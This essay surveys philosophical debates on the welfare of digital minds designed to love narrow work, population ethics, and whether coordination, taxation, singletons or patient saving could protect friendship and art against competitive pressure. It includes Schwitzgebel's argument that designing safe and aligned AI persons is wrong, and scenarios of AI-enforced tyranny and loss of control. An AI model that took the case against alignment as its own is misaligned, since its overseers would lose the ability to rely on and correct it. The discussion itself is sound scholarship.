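Mira spends all day looking at photographs of bolts and marking the cracked ones. Each crack she finds gives her a small thrill. She is as intelligent as most humans. She has no friends, has never wanted any, and would be annoyed if somebody gave her the afternoon off.

The philosopher Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), sorted theories of what makes a life go well into three groups. On the first, hedonism, only pleasure and pain count, so Mira has an excellent life. A hedonist cannot call it impoverished, except in the sense that it could have contained more pleasure. He must also accept that she is better off than a novelist with close friends and an ordinary share of bad days, provided her thrills add up to more pleasure overall, and that she would lose nothing if an engineer took away the bolts and switched on the thrill directly.

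John Stuart Mill tried to avoid such conclusions by ranking pleasures by quality as well as quantity, which is why he preferred Socrates dissatisfied to a fool satisfied. His test for the higher pleasure was which one people choose when they know both. The test is hard to apply to Mira, because she and a sociable human could each spend a week with bolts and a week with friends and still disagree, each preferring what suits the mind they already have.

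On the second kind of theory, a life goes well to the extent that a person gets what she wants. Mira gets everything she wants, which few humans do. One could count only the desires she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, but she might still want bolts after reading every novel about friendship. John Rawls accepted a similar result in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He imagined an intelligent man who solves difficult mathematical problems for a living but whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass, and he concluded that counting grass is the good for this man.

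The trouble with the theory that well-being consists of getting what you want is that an employer could make workers better off by removing any wish he does not intend to grant. Suppose Mira is the edited copy of a woman who loved parties. A defender of the theory can object that the edit went against that woman's wish to stay as she was, but he cannot say that Mira's life is going badly now.

The third kind of theory lists things that are good for a person whether or not she wants them. The lists vary, but many include friendship, knowledge, achievement and the appreciation of beauty. Of the three kinds of theory, only this one straightforwardly implies that Mira's life is impoverished. Bostrom seems to rely on something like it when he writes that a world of conscious drudges would be "radically impoverished in terms of the qualities that give value to life".

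Someone who believes in such a list has to explain where it comes from. If it comes from human nature, it may not apply to Mira, who shares little of it. Steve Petersen (2007), in *The ethics of robot servitude*, applies this thought to Aristotle's view that a creature flourishes by performing its function well. A robot designed to do laundry would flourish by doing laundry. If the list applies to every possible mind, Mira lacks something that she will never miss and could not enjoy.

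A life can lack some goods and still be worth living. Mira has pleasure and perhaps some achievement, so one can regret that she has no friends without regretting that she exists. Parfit was interested in a mixed theory, on which the best thing for a person is to enjoy what is worth enjoying. Mira's life rates poorly on that theory because a cracked bolt is not worth so much delight. Introducing her to people would not help, and the only way to have a better life in her place would have been to create somebody else.

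### Ten billion rich lives or ten trillion busy ones

The complaint about Mira's world is therefore partly a comparison between possible populations. Suppose one future contains 10 billion people with rich lives, each at a welfare of 80, and another contains 10 trillion workers, each at a welfare of 1. Zero is the point at which a life is neither good nor bad for the person living it. Total welfare is 800 billion in the first future and 10 trillion in the second, so the workers' future has 12.5 times the total welfare but one-eightieth of the average.

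Parfit used the name "repugnant conclusion" for the claim that a large enough population of people with lives barely worth living would be better than 10 billion people with very good lives. Judging populations by their average welfare avoids this conclusion but leads to other odd results. A world with a single hermit at a welfare of 81 would be better than a world with 10 billion people at 80. The birth of a child with a welfare of 79 would make the larger world worse, even if she is delighted to be alive and harms nobody.

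A version of Parfit's "mere addition paradox" also reaches the repugnant conclusion, in two steps that look harmless. The first step starts with the 10 billion people at 80 and adds 10 trillion workers at 1 on distant planets, without affecting the original people. Petersen finds it hard to say that this makes things worse, because then the birth of a dolphin, which has only simple pleasures, would make things worse too. The second step gives everyone a welfare of 1.1, which raises total welfare from 10.8 trillion to about 11 trillion and removes the huge inequality. If neither step makes things worse, a world where every life is barely worth living is at least as good as the original one. Petersen admits that he has no solution and that "what stumps Parfit stumps me".

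The first step only adds Mira to an empty corner of the universe, whereas in the future Bostrom fears, single-minded workers replace people with richer lives. Someone can agree that adding her does no harm and still object to filling the universe with workers like her.

Small errors in the figures greatly change the total. If the workers' welfare is 0.08, the two futures have the same total. If it is minus 1, the workers' future contains 10 trillion people who would have been better off never existing. If the only possibilities are 1 and minus 1, the workers' future has the higher expected total only when the probability of 1 is above 54 percent. Nobody can measure a human's welfare that precisely, let alone the welfare of a kind of mind that does not exist yet.

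A welfare score of 1 might be right for a tired emulation who only just prefers living to not living, but not every theory would put Mira that low. If pleasure is all that counts, she might be at 90, and 10 trillion workers like her would have higher average and total welfare than the rich lives. On an objective list theory, she might be at 20. The workers would then have 250 times the total welfare of the rich lives, but a quarter of the average. We therefore have to decide what makes a life go well before we can say which future the total or average rule favours.

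Both rules also leave out how the lives came about and how much they differ. If the 10 trillion workers are copies of a thousand people, there are 10 billion copies of each, and the last copy's life counts for as much as the first's, even if both do the same work.

The choice would also usually include more than two futures. Perhaps the same hardware could run 5 trillion workers who had half of each day to themselves and a welfare of 10 each. Their total welfare would be 50 trillion, five times that of the busier workers, and their average would be ten times as high. Competition gives employers no reason to aim for this, because they earn money from what the workers produce, not from the workers' welfare.

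### Minds designed to want to serve

Adding up welfare also leaves out whether creating Mira would wrong her. Petersen defends "engineered robot servitude", the building and employing of nonhuman persons designed to want to do tasks that humans find unpleasant. He imagines a robot that finds the look and smell of clean clothes as rewarding as humans find an orgasm, and comes to your home hoping to do laundry. He agrees that slavery is wrong for any kind of person, but he thinks a slave has to be someone who works against her will. He also points out that a robot might find our enjoyment of tea as strange as its passion for laundry may seem to us.

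The usual objection is that if we may design robots to love menial work, we may also engineer humans to love it, like the Deltas in *Brave New World*. Petersen agrees that engineering such humans seems wrong, but argues that it is surprisingly hard to say why, and that the explanations that work for humans fail for robots. A Kantian must not treat a person merely as a means, but letting a robot do the laundry it wants to do respects its own ends. An Aristotelian can say that humans have a natural way of living well and that it is wrong to engineer them away from it, but robots have no such nature. People who object that the servant misses higher pleasures are usually comparing it with a different being who might have existed instead.

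In a later chapter, *Designing People to Serve* (2011), Petersen imagines a machine, the Person-o-Matic, that can make any kind of person at the push of a button. Suppose that natural selection had produced humans who liked nothing better than helping others. It would be odd to call them less free than we are. The machine could make a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of one of them, and Petersen sees no reason why the duplicate should be less free because someone designed it.

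Petersen restricts his defence to minds that have these desires from the start. He considers it plainly wrong to give an existing person servile desires that she would have rejected. By that standard, much of what Alexander expects employers to do would be wrong, because every emulation begins with the tastes and memories of a human being. Petersen would allow Mira if an engineer built her from nothing. If she is an edited copy of the woman who loved parties, it matters whether that woman agreed to the edit. He also thinks that nobody can own a person of any kind, and that a robot built to love laundry would have to be free to leave if it reasoned its way out of that desire.

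In *Against Willing Servitude*, Bales (2024) grants that the servants might be happy, free to leave at any time and never required to do anything immoral. He argues that creating them would still impair their autonomy, meaning their ability to govern themselves.

Part of the problem is that the servants' desires would all depend on someone else's. A servant would vacuum because a human wants a clean room, and cook because a human wants dinner. Bales compares this arrangement to the philosopher Thomas Hill's example of a deferential wife, who buys the clothes her husband prefers and invites the guests he wants to see. Hill thinks she lacks self-respect. Bales adds that even the most servile human has many wishes of her own, whereas his AI servants would have none.

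How the servants came to want their work also matters. Bales borrows a story from the philosopher Alfred Mele about two graduate students. Ann works hard by nature, and Beth does not until the dean hypnotises her and makes her Ann's psychological twin. They now have much the same desires, but only Ann seems to be living her own life. If that is right, two similar minds can differ in autonomy because of their histories, and Petersen cannot assume that his duplicate is as free as the original.

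But Beth had other desires before the dean interfered, so Petersen would also condemn what the dean did. Bales needs a further argument to cover minds that had no earlier desires, and he considers two. The first, which follows Mele, is that a creator compels a creature by giving it a desire it cannot in practice shed. The second, which Bales prefers, is that a creator shows disrespect by directing all of a person's agency toward the creator's own wishes.

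Mira is a harder case for Bales than a robot butler. She loves bolts, not service, and would go on inspecting them even if nobody needed any, so her desires do not depend on anyone else's. Bales would still object if an engineer had made her that way to save on wages. But he says that only an agent can show disrespect, and in Bostrom's scenario there may be no such engineer. Firms whose inspectors happened to like bolts slightly more might have grown slightly faster, until workers like Mira were everywhere.

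Mele's test would still count against Mira, since she cannot give up her love of bolts, however she acquired it. Humans cannot give up hunger either, but Bales replies that we have many other desires, including some that we can give up. Mira then differs from us largely in having only one interest, which is close to the complaint that her life lacks most of the goods on the objective list.

One could object that Mira has no grounds for complaint, because she would not exist if nobody had made her this way. Bales answers that an act can be wrong even if it leaves nobody worse off. A husband who changes his wife's restaurant order while she is away from the table, because he thinks she should eat something healthier, may wrong her without harming her. Bales also cites the philosopher Gregory Kavka's case of a couple who have a child only to sell it into slavery, which is wrong even if the child's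 life is worth living. But an owner will force the child to do things it hates, and nobody forces Mira to do anything, so this example is a stronger argument against slavery than against contented work.

Bales concludes that there are strong reasons not to create willing servants, though other considerations could sometimes outweigh those reasons. He admits that he may be projecting human concerns onto minds that do not share them.

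Pruss (2026) takes the stricter view that making a person for any purpose of ours treats that person as a mere means, even if the purpose is for them to live a free life of their own. But creating someone for a purpose does not obviously wrong them. Parents sometimes have a second child to give the first one company, and few people object if they then let the second child go her own way.

Eric Schwitzgebel (2025) begins *New Paper in Draft* with Klara, the "Artificial Friend" in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*. She is as intelligent as a human and utterly devoted to Josie, a disabled girl. At the end of the book she stands in a junkyard, thinking with serene satisfaction about her years of service. In the paper, *Against Designing "Safe" and "Aligned" AI Persons (Even If They're Happy)*, Schwitzgebel calls an AI system safe if we can rely on it never to act against human interests,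 and aligned if its goals match ours. He opposes designing AI systems to be safe and aligned if their moral standing is similar to a human's. He thinks we would have done the equivalent of creating a master race and "a race of self-abnegating slaves", however delighted the servants were.

He objects to the relation between the two groups, so making the servants happier does not answer his objection. But the objection applies only where there is somebody to serve. In the all-work-and-no-fun world, Mira's bolts may go into machines that make more hardware for more inspectors, and the work may never serve anyone like Josie.

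Marxists could still ask whether these workers are objectively alienated, however content they feel. The woman who loved parties could make friends and her edited copy cannot, so the edit took away something the copy would otherwise have had. A laundry robot built from scratch has not lost friendship. But both workers may lack any control over what they make and how fast they work, which Marx also counted as alienation, even if neither minds. Both are also intelligent enough to ask whether their work is worth doing, and if a designer has made sure that asking can never change what they want, he has cut them off from that capacity.

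### Nick Land's rejection of the complaint

All these critics assume that some things are worth having for their own sake, even if they are no use in competition. The British philosopher Nick Land rejects that assumption. His blog post "Against Orthogonality" attacks the thesis, stated in *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012), that how intelligent an agent is places almost no limit on what its final goals could be. If the thesis is right, a superintelligence might care about nothing but bolts.

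In *Of Machines and Monkeys*, Pollack quotes the central passages of Land's post. Land begins with what he calls "Omohundro drives", after the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. These are aims such as self-preservation, efficiency, creativity and acquiring resources, which help achieve almost any other goal. Most writers treat them as means, but Land says they "exhaust the domain of real purposes", and that nature has never produced a final value except by the "hypertrophy", or overgrowth, of an instrumental one.

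Friendship illustrates Land's point. Our ancestors needed allies, those who enjoyed having allies kept more of them, and eventually people wanted friends even when friends were no use. On his view, there was never any higher purpose, so an economy that drops friendship only gives up a means that people had come to want for its own sake. Elsewhere he dismisses such human attachments as "monkey business".

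*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a recent defence of Land, starts from the more modest claim that beliefs and values do not separate cleanly, so some of an agent's values change as it learns to think better. It then claims that these changes have a direction, and that the drives are more than tools for pursuing arbitrary ends. Selection could supply such a direction, since agents that always want more resources will tend to outgrow agents that stop when they have enough.

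Land's account of where values come from is close to Bostrom's and may well be right, but Land's conclusion does not follow from it. If an instrumental value can become a final one, then nature does produce final values, and friendship is now one of them. A person who sits with a dying friend gains no resources or ally, but she is not mistaken about what she wants.

Pollack, who sides with what he calls the monkeys, argues that if there is something beyond nature, people may have purposes that evolution did not give them, and Land cannot know that they don't. If there is nothing beyond nature, no purpose, including the growth of intelligence, has any special authority. Pollack would then be free to choose the health and happiness of human societies as his goal, or to love his neighbour.

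Land could answer that Pollack's choice makes no difference, because agents that want intelligence and resources will win. That is a prediction about who will control the future, and Bostrom's example of a plague that kills every mammal shows that winning does not make an outcome good. Few people would say openly that the winner of a contest deserves the world, but Bostrom suspects that people still hold a form of this view when they defer to the natural order. Land might say that germs are stupid and his winners would be brilliant. He would then be praising them for their intelligence rather than for winning, and he would need to explain why intelligence is worth more than everything it replaced.

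If Land's prediction is correct, contented workers are no more secure than friendship. Mira's thrill at finding a crack would last only as long as it made her a better inspector. Bostrom thinks pleasure and pain might eventually disappear, because an advanced mind may work better by representing its goals explicitly than by using a system of rewards. An inspector that felt nothing, found just as many cracks and cost slightly less to run would take Mira's job.

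## Whether coordination, property or patience could protect what is valued

Mira keeps her job, and her pleasure in it, only until a cheaper inspector turns up. To make her more secure, or to make room for people who want friends as well as work, someone would have to stop cheaper inspectors from appearing, change the rules so that being cheaper was not enough, or own so much that the competition did not matter. Bostrom considered these options in 2004 and settled on a singleton. Later writers have looked for something less drastic, and some put their hopes in people willing to compete hard now and enjoy themselves afterwards.

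### Stopping unwanted workers from appearing

Random copying errors would be fairly easy to prevent. Software can check that a copy of an emulation matches the original before anyone runs it, and Bostrom thinks engineers could encrypt self-replicating machines so that almost any random change would break them.

But minds also change without any copying error. An emulation might learn a new skill, install a better memory or take up a new creed, and end up caring only about output. Bostrom doubts that anyone could predict all such changes. Preventing them might mean banning experiments on oneself and never reorganising society, which he thinks would be undesirable in itself.

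He suggests a partial safeguard called a "safety pact". Before an emulation alters her mind, she gives a trusted friend, or a copy of herself, the authority to undo the alteration if she would not have approved of the result beforehand. This protects her from changes she would regret, but it does not stop other emulations who want to become more single-minded.

Bostrom assumes that some people alive today would happily copy themselves and give up leisure. Prevention would require them to disappear from the population, and he sees no practical and ethical way to bring that about. He therefore gives prevention only a supporting role, for example through laws against building powerful AI systems whose goals are hostile to human values.

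### Taxing work and paying for leisure

Even if a government cannot keep single-minded workers out, it can change what makes a worker successful. Bostrom would tax the outsourcing of mental work and subsidise eudaemonic agents. He prefers a tax to a ban because outsourcing is often the most efficient way to get something done. Suppose a language module saves an emulation 10 credits when she drafts a contract and 1 credit when she writes to her sister. With a tax of 3 credits per use, she will still hire the module for the contract but write to her sister herself.

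The same method could protect free time. In the earlier example, a digital worker cost 16 credits a day to run, competition pushed the wage down to 1 credit an hour, and a worker who took four hours off was 4 credits short. Suppose there are equal numbers of 16-hour and 12-hour workers, and the government takes about 2.3 credits a day from each 16-hour worker and gives the same amount to each 12-hour worker. Both kinds then break even at a wage of about 1.14 credits an hour, so neither can outgrow the other. Customers pay 14 percent more for an hour's work as a result.

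Labour laws did something similar for human workers, and digital workers would need such rules even if they owned their hardware and nobody produced for profit.

### Why a free market might not be enough

An economist might object that people who value friendship can pay for it themselves. Governments do not usually tax investment to make people enjoy their money sooner, and a free market might produce the right balance between earning and enjoying on its own. Bostrom doubts that it would, partly because property rights might fail. Single-minded agents could rob those who value friendship, in a coup or a long series of small raids, or persuade governments to pass laws in their own favour. The agents who value friendship could steal too, but they would be less productive, so Bostrom expects them to lose more than they gained.

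Some eudaemonic agents, or some of their copies, may also come to care only about output, and the group will shrink unless as many others change in the opposite direction. If it loses one member in a thousand at each round of copying and nobody joins, about 37 percent will be left after 1,000 rounds, which would take about 19 years at one round a week.

Bostrom's remaining worry is free riding. Suppose a million people would each gladly give 10 credits to ensure that somebody is still playing music in a thousand years, and that 10 million credits would be enough. Each knows that her own 10 credits will make almost no difference, so she spends them on something else and the fund stays empty. Free riding is much less of a problem for someone who wants to play music this evening, since she gets the benefit of whatever she spends on it.

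If disputes over property led to war, Bostrom thinks eudaemonic agents and their rivals would probably join various shifting alliances together rather than fight as two opposing sides, so some eudaemonic agents might end up among the winners. But everyone would have spent heavily on weapons and guards, many would have died, and someone might have used a weapon that killed them all. If the winning alliance then enforced basic laws on its members and had no rivals left, it would be a kind of singleton, which Bostrom would rather create without a war.

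### Why the rules would have to cover everyone

A country that introduced this tax alone would fall behind its rivals, as Bostrom expects of any country that protects free time. An hour's work would cost 1.14 credits there and 1 credit in an untaxed neighbouring country, so customers would buy from the neighbour. The first country could put a tariff on the neighbour's services, but the neighbour would still produce more per credit spent on hardware and could spend the difference on weapons. A singleton would avoid this problem because it would have no rivals.

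Bostrom thinks a singleton could allow a great deal of novelty and experiment without managing everyone's lives, because it could step in later if something became dangerous. But it would have to govern settlers thousands of light-years away and prevent its own members from overthrowing it. His solution is to give every settler a basic desire to obey the singleton's fundamental laws, one of which would require settlers to give their descendants the same desire. The singleton could put off settling distant stars until it could do this reliably.

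Bostrom suggests that better surveillance and lie detection might help to bring about a singleton, as might a run of disasters that made a divided world look too dangerous. He also points to the long historical trend towards larger political units. Assadi sees the same trend, but observes that no state has ever ruled the whole world. Even a world government that lasted a million years would rule for only a tiny fraction of the time that Earth can still support life.

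### Assadi's three conditions

Assadi thinks world government is only one of the conditions that could let people choose their future. Existing international bodies might become a world government if they gained the power to enforce their decisions. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for instance, can offer or withhold help with nuclear power but cannot use force. One country could also conquer the rest. Britain's share of world output rose from about 1 percent to about 15 percent with the Industrial Revolution, and a similar leap could take a country from 15 percent to about 95 percent. Or a world government could come from an unexpected movement. In the year 600, anyone wondering who might unite the Middle East and North Africa would have compared the Persian and Byzantine empires and missed the rise of Islam.

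Strong coordination among many powers could also work. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, faced much the same problem as Alexander's fish farmers and solved it without a government. They limited the number of licences, divided the sea into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Every day each fisher moved along by one spot, so everyone had a turn at the best places. The fishers also enforced the rules themselves.

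They could easily see a boat in the wrong place, whereas states find it harder to check on one another and to make promises that others will believe. Assadi discusses some possible aids, such as having countries deposit large sums that they would lose if they broke a treaty, or jointly build robots to enforce it. But whoever helps to build these robots may sabotage them. A 2015 programming contest asked entrants to write software that appeared to inspect nuclear warheads honestly but secretly cheated. The winning program could pass off an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead, so a country could get credit for dismantling weapons that it had kept.

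Finally, defence might become so much easier than attack that a community could ignore its rivals. The foragers of the Andaman Islands, in the Indian Ocean, kept their way of life while farmers took over the continents, because for a long time farmers could not reach them. The distances between stars might protect people in a similar way.

Assadi argues that without any of these conditions it is hard to see what would stop competition from deciding the future. If nothing else could, the chance of what he calls an evolutionary future has a lower bound:

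P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Assadi gives no figures. If the three probabilities are 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6, the bound is their product, about 0.29. The true figure could be higher, because a world government might exist and still let competition run. Getting the bound below 1 percent would take probabilities of about 0.2 each, which means being fairly sure at every step that the protection will arrive. All this assumes that civilisation survives. A 20 percent chance that humanity first dies out or loses control to AI systems would lower 0.29 to about 0.24.

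An evolutionary future need not be bad, so none of these numbers is the probability of a disaster. If Hanson is right about what makes workers productive, such a future could be full of emulations who sing together and have close friends.

### Competing now and enjoying later

A strong defence helps only people who still own something when it becomes available. Some writers therefore think that people who care about friendship and art should compete as hard as anyone else until they are safe, and then spend what they have gained. Assadi traces this argument to Carl Shulman, who made it in 2012.

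Shulman imagined two civilisations that start to settle an empty universe at about the same time. One wants to fill it with rich, happy lives, and the other wants only to spread. The first can also begin by spreading as fast as possible, using automatic probes that build more probes wherever they land. Each probe has to carry a huge store of technical knowledge anyway, so an extra instruction to create good lives at the end adds almost nothing. If it slows the probes by one part in a trillion, they fall behind by a hundredth of a light-year over ten billion light-years. A gap like that would eventually matter in an endless universe, but settlement has a limit because the expansion of space puts most galaxies permanently out of reach.

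The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2013), in *Why might the future be good?*, generalised this, arguing that natural selection favours patience. Anyone who cares about the distant future has a reason to survive and gather resources, whether she wants to fill the universe with happy people or with copies of herself. Patient investors end up with more money than impatient ones. Christiano argues that selection has not worked this way so far because animals rarely plan far ahead and humans cannot make their children share their values, but machines might be able to plan far ahead and make their successors share their values.

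Suppose all wealth earns 5 percent a year, continuously compounded. Hobbyists, who own 99 percent of it, spend 2 percent of their wealth each year on enjoyment, while their rivals spend 0.5 percent. The hobbyists' wealth grows at 3 percent and their rivals' at 4.5 percent, so the ratio of the hobbyists' wealth to their rivals' after *t* years is 99*e*^(−0.015*t*).

| Year | Hobbyists' share of all wealth | Hobbyists' wealth compared with the start |
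|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 1 |
| 100 | 96% | 20 times |
| 200 | 83% | 400 times |
| 306 | 50% | 9,700 times |
| 400 | 20% | 163,000 times |
| 600 | 1.2% | 66 million times |

The hobbyists lose only in the second of Bostrom's two senses, since they become enormously rich while their share shrinks. As long as both groups earn the same rate of return, the shares change only because of the 1.5-point gap in their spending, whatever that rate is.

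If the hobbyists cut their spending to 0.5 percent of their wealth a year, they will keep their 99 percent for as long as the contest lasts. At first they will live on a quarter of what they used to spend. But their wealth will grow faster, and after about 92 years they will be spending more each year than they would have without the cut. The sacrifice is therefore temporary for people who live for centuries, but if lifespans are ordinary, the first few generations bear almost all of it.

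Only owners have this option. An emulation who earns just enough to cover her running costs has nothing to save, and if she puts off seeing her friends until the contest is over, she may not live to see them.

### Who else is patient

Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, tests Christiano's argument with an equation that biologists use for competing species. A group's share of the population, *x*, changes at the rate *x*(*f* − *f̄*), where *f* is the rate at which the group spreads and *f̄* is the average rate for the whole population. The hobbyists' share of wealth follows the same rule.

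In Crawford's example, people who care about the long term and have good values start at 1 percent of the population and spread at a rate of 1.5. Fanatics start at 0.2 percent and spread at 1.8, and everyone else spreads at 1. The group with good values grows to just over 20 percent, then declines as the fanatics overtake it. Crawford does not predict this outcome, and thinks it implausible that any one group would spread fastest forever. But fanatics can be extremely patient, so selection for patience does not necessarily favor people who love music or company.

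Crawford adds that people who think carefully about the distant future may hesitate to act drastically because they know how badly it could turn out. A ruler who thinks only about the next few years might remake a country's institutions without such hesitation, and the effects could far outlast the ruler.

Christiano is more hopeful about the values that would prevail. He expects most people's long-term preferences to be fairly generous, and guesses that a future built on a mixture of them would be perhaps ten times worse than one built on his own values, but probably not a thousand times worse. He also thinks people who deliberately try to make the world good would create most of its value even if they controlled only 1 percent of its resources. If so, hobbyists with 1.2 percent could still do a lot of good, provided they wanted to create good lives for others as well as themselves.

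A reader objected that the first machines with stable values might be too inefficient to survive competition from cruder designs. Christiano replied that he expected people to deal with the problem, meaning he thought the probability was above 50 percent but below 90.

### Whether property and tastes would last

In the table, the hobbyists keep their fortune until year 306 without a revolution, a confiscation or a lost war, which few real owners have managed. They must also earn as much as their rivals, which might not be possible if growth speeds up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, gives an example in which two economies follow the same accelerating curve, *e* raised to the power *t*², but one is a single time unit ahead. The leader is about 20 times as large when *t* is 1 and about 150 times as large when *t* is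 2, so a latecomer who was just as thrifty would still fall further behind.

The hobbyists do not have to compete through their own labour. In his talk *Can goodness compete?* (July 2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes the labour people pay for, the values that direct it, and the things those values concern. Parents who hire a security guard to keep their children safe don't need to be good at fighting. Rich hobbyists could likewise let AI systems compete for them, as Davidson suggested, and spend the proceeds on dinners and concerts. Carlsmith calls this an odd picture of the future, but it shows how human values could stay competitive even if human labour did not.

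The taste for dinners and concerts would also have to last. In *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe*, Hanson notes that families often go from rags to riches and back within three generations, because people who build wealth rarely pass the habit on to their grandchildren. He says religions and ideologies last longer because they work hard to teach the young and keep their converts. Hobbyists might therefore need an institution like a church to preserve their reasons for saving.

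Even a slow shift in heirs' values would matter. Suppose the hobbyists save as much as their rivals, but each year 1 percent of their wealth passes to heirs who would rather keep accumulating it than ever enjoy it. After 300 years the hobbyists hold about 5 percent of all wealth. If the loss is 0.1 percent a year, they still hold about 73 percent. Saving might itself encourage this shift, since people who have practised thrift for centuries may come to like it for its own sake, much as Marx's saver did.

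Digital minds could resist drift in their goals better than families can. Assadi points out that AI systems need not age or die, and that their owners could reset them to an earlier state if their goals began to change. But the hobbyists would have to decide in advance exactly what they wanted to preserve.

### Rivals who want only to grow

Carlsmith thinks many discussions of competition mix up two problems. In one, everyone ends up worse off than they could have been, as in an arms race or among Alexander's fish farmers. Everyone would gain from an agreement, so Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that better technology will help them reach one.

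The harder problem arises when one side's values give it an advantage. Christiano's argument depends on what Carlsmith calls the "strategy-stealing assumption", that people with good values can copy whatever their rivals do. The assumption holds quite well against someone who wants to fill the universe with paperclips, because both sides want resources left at the end and can follow the same plan until then. Both would also be glad to avoid waste along the way.

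Carlsmith contrasts this with "locusts", agents who want only to grow and consume as fast as possible. Suppose burning a whole galaxy would let a fleet reach the next one 1 percent sooner. People who want to live in the galaxy will refuse, and so will someone who wants to turn it into paperclips, but the locusts will do it at once. Nobody can offer them a deal to stop, because they want to burn galaxies.

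Good values could be a handicap in competition. People who refuse to lie or exploit others give up some ways of winning, and people who care about fragile human bodies have something an enemy can threaten. If the most productive arrangement makes its workers miserable, as Bostrom fears it might, people with good values who copy it will cause the misery they hoped to avoid.

How much locusts would destroy depends largely on whether defence is easier than attack in space. One reader of Carlsmith's talk put the chance that defence is easier at perhaps 80 percent, and so estimated that leaving locusts alone would lose about 20 percent of the future's value, which would still be a very large loss. Carlsmith is surprised at how confident people are about space warfare, which nobody has experienced.

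He also doubts that a universe of locusts would be worthless. The locusts would need spaceships and great intelligence, and perhaps any mind that can think about itself is conscious. Cooperation might survive because it is useful, though he is less hopeful about kindness to the weak. Still, he finds it plausible that unlimited competition would be really bad, so he thinks the best futures would need to restrain it a good deal, at least among locusts.

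### The dangers of control

To prevent locusts from arising, a ruler must be able to find and stop them everywhere, and could use the same power against anyone else. Carlsmith compares such a ruler to Cronus, who in Greek myth swallowed his children because a prophecy said one of them would overthrow him. Even a ruler who is not a tyrant might behave like a guild or monopoly, keeping newcomers out while standards slip.

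Tyranny would be harder to escape if it covered the whole world. Assadi quotes an essay in which Bryan Caplan, Hanson's critic, argues that a global totalitarian state could stagnate without falling behind, because it would have no rivals. Its people also could not see a better way of life across the border. Competition between states has often been cruel, but it has also brought down some very bad governments.

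AI could make such a regime more durable than any in the past, because the regime would no longer depend on human soldiers and officials. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that it could save a perfectly loyal AI system and keep replacing its staff with copies. Treaties could become just as hard to change, since machines might keep enforcing an agreement after both sides regretted it.

A singleton with good intentions could also make a mistake permanent. If one had formed in 1750, its founders might well have written slavery into its basic laws, and Bostrom's settlers would then have carried those laws to other stars. Brian Tomasik, whom Assadi cites as a sceptic about the argument from patience, has a related worry about present values. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, he argues that settling space would probably multiply suffering even if humans stayed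 in control. For example, settlers might fill new planets with wild animals that lead miserable lives, and many people would see those planets as a triumph.

Suppose that without a singleton there is a 30 percent chance of losing friendship, play and art, that a singleton would reduce this to 5 percent, and that permanent tyranny would be just as bad. The singleton is then worth creating only if it has less than a 25 percent chance of turning into a tyranny. If tyranny would be twice as bad, the limit is 12.5 percent. Nobody can estimate these probabilities with any confidence. Assadi warns that efforts to prevent value erosion may also achieve little, because anyone's decisions make less difference as competitive pressure grows.

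MacAskill and Moorhouse want democratic countries to share control of data centres and chip production, so that no single government or company can dominate the rest. Sharing control would make a dictatorship less likely, but it would also preserve the rivalry between powers that Bostrom wanted to end.

They also expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade, which would leave little time to work out a compromise. They estimate that sending out 10 billion one-kilogram probes at 99 percent of the speed of light would take less energy than the Sun gives off in a minute. Whoever launched first could claim much of the reachable universe before anyone had agreed on rules for it. They therefore urge governments to start designing those rules now.

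Assadi suggests that strong coordination may be more promising than a world government. The powers could, for example, agree only to limit how many copies of a digital worker anyone may run, which would keep wages above subsistence and leave people free to spend their evenings as they liked. This would intrude much less than Bostrom's control over evolution. But an extra worker is only a computer file, so inspectors would need access to every large data centre in the world, and to smaller ones too once a digital worker could run on cheap hardware.
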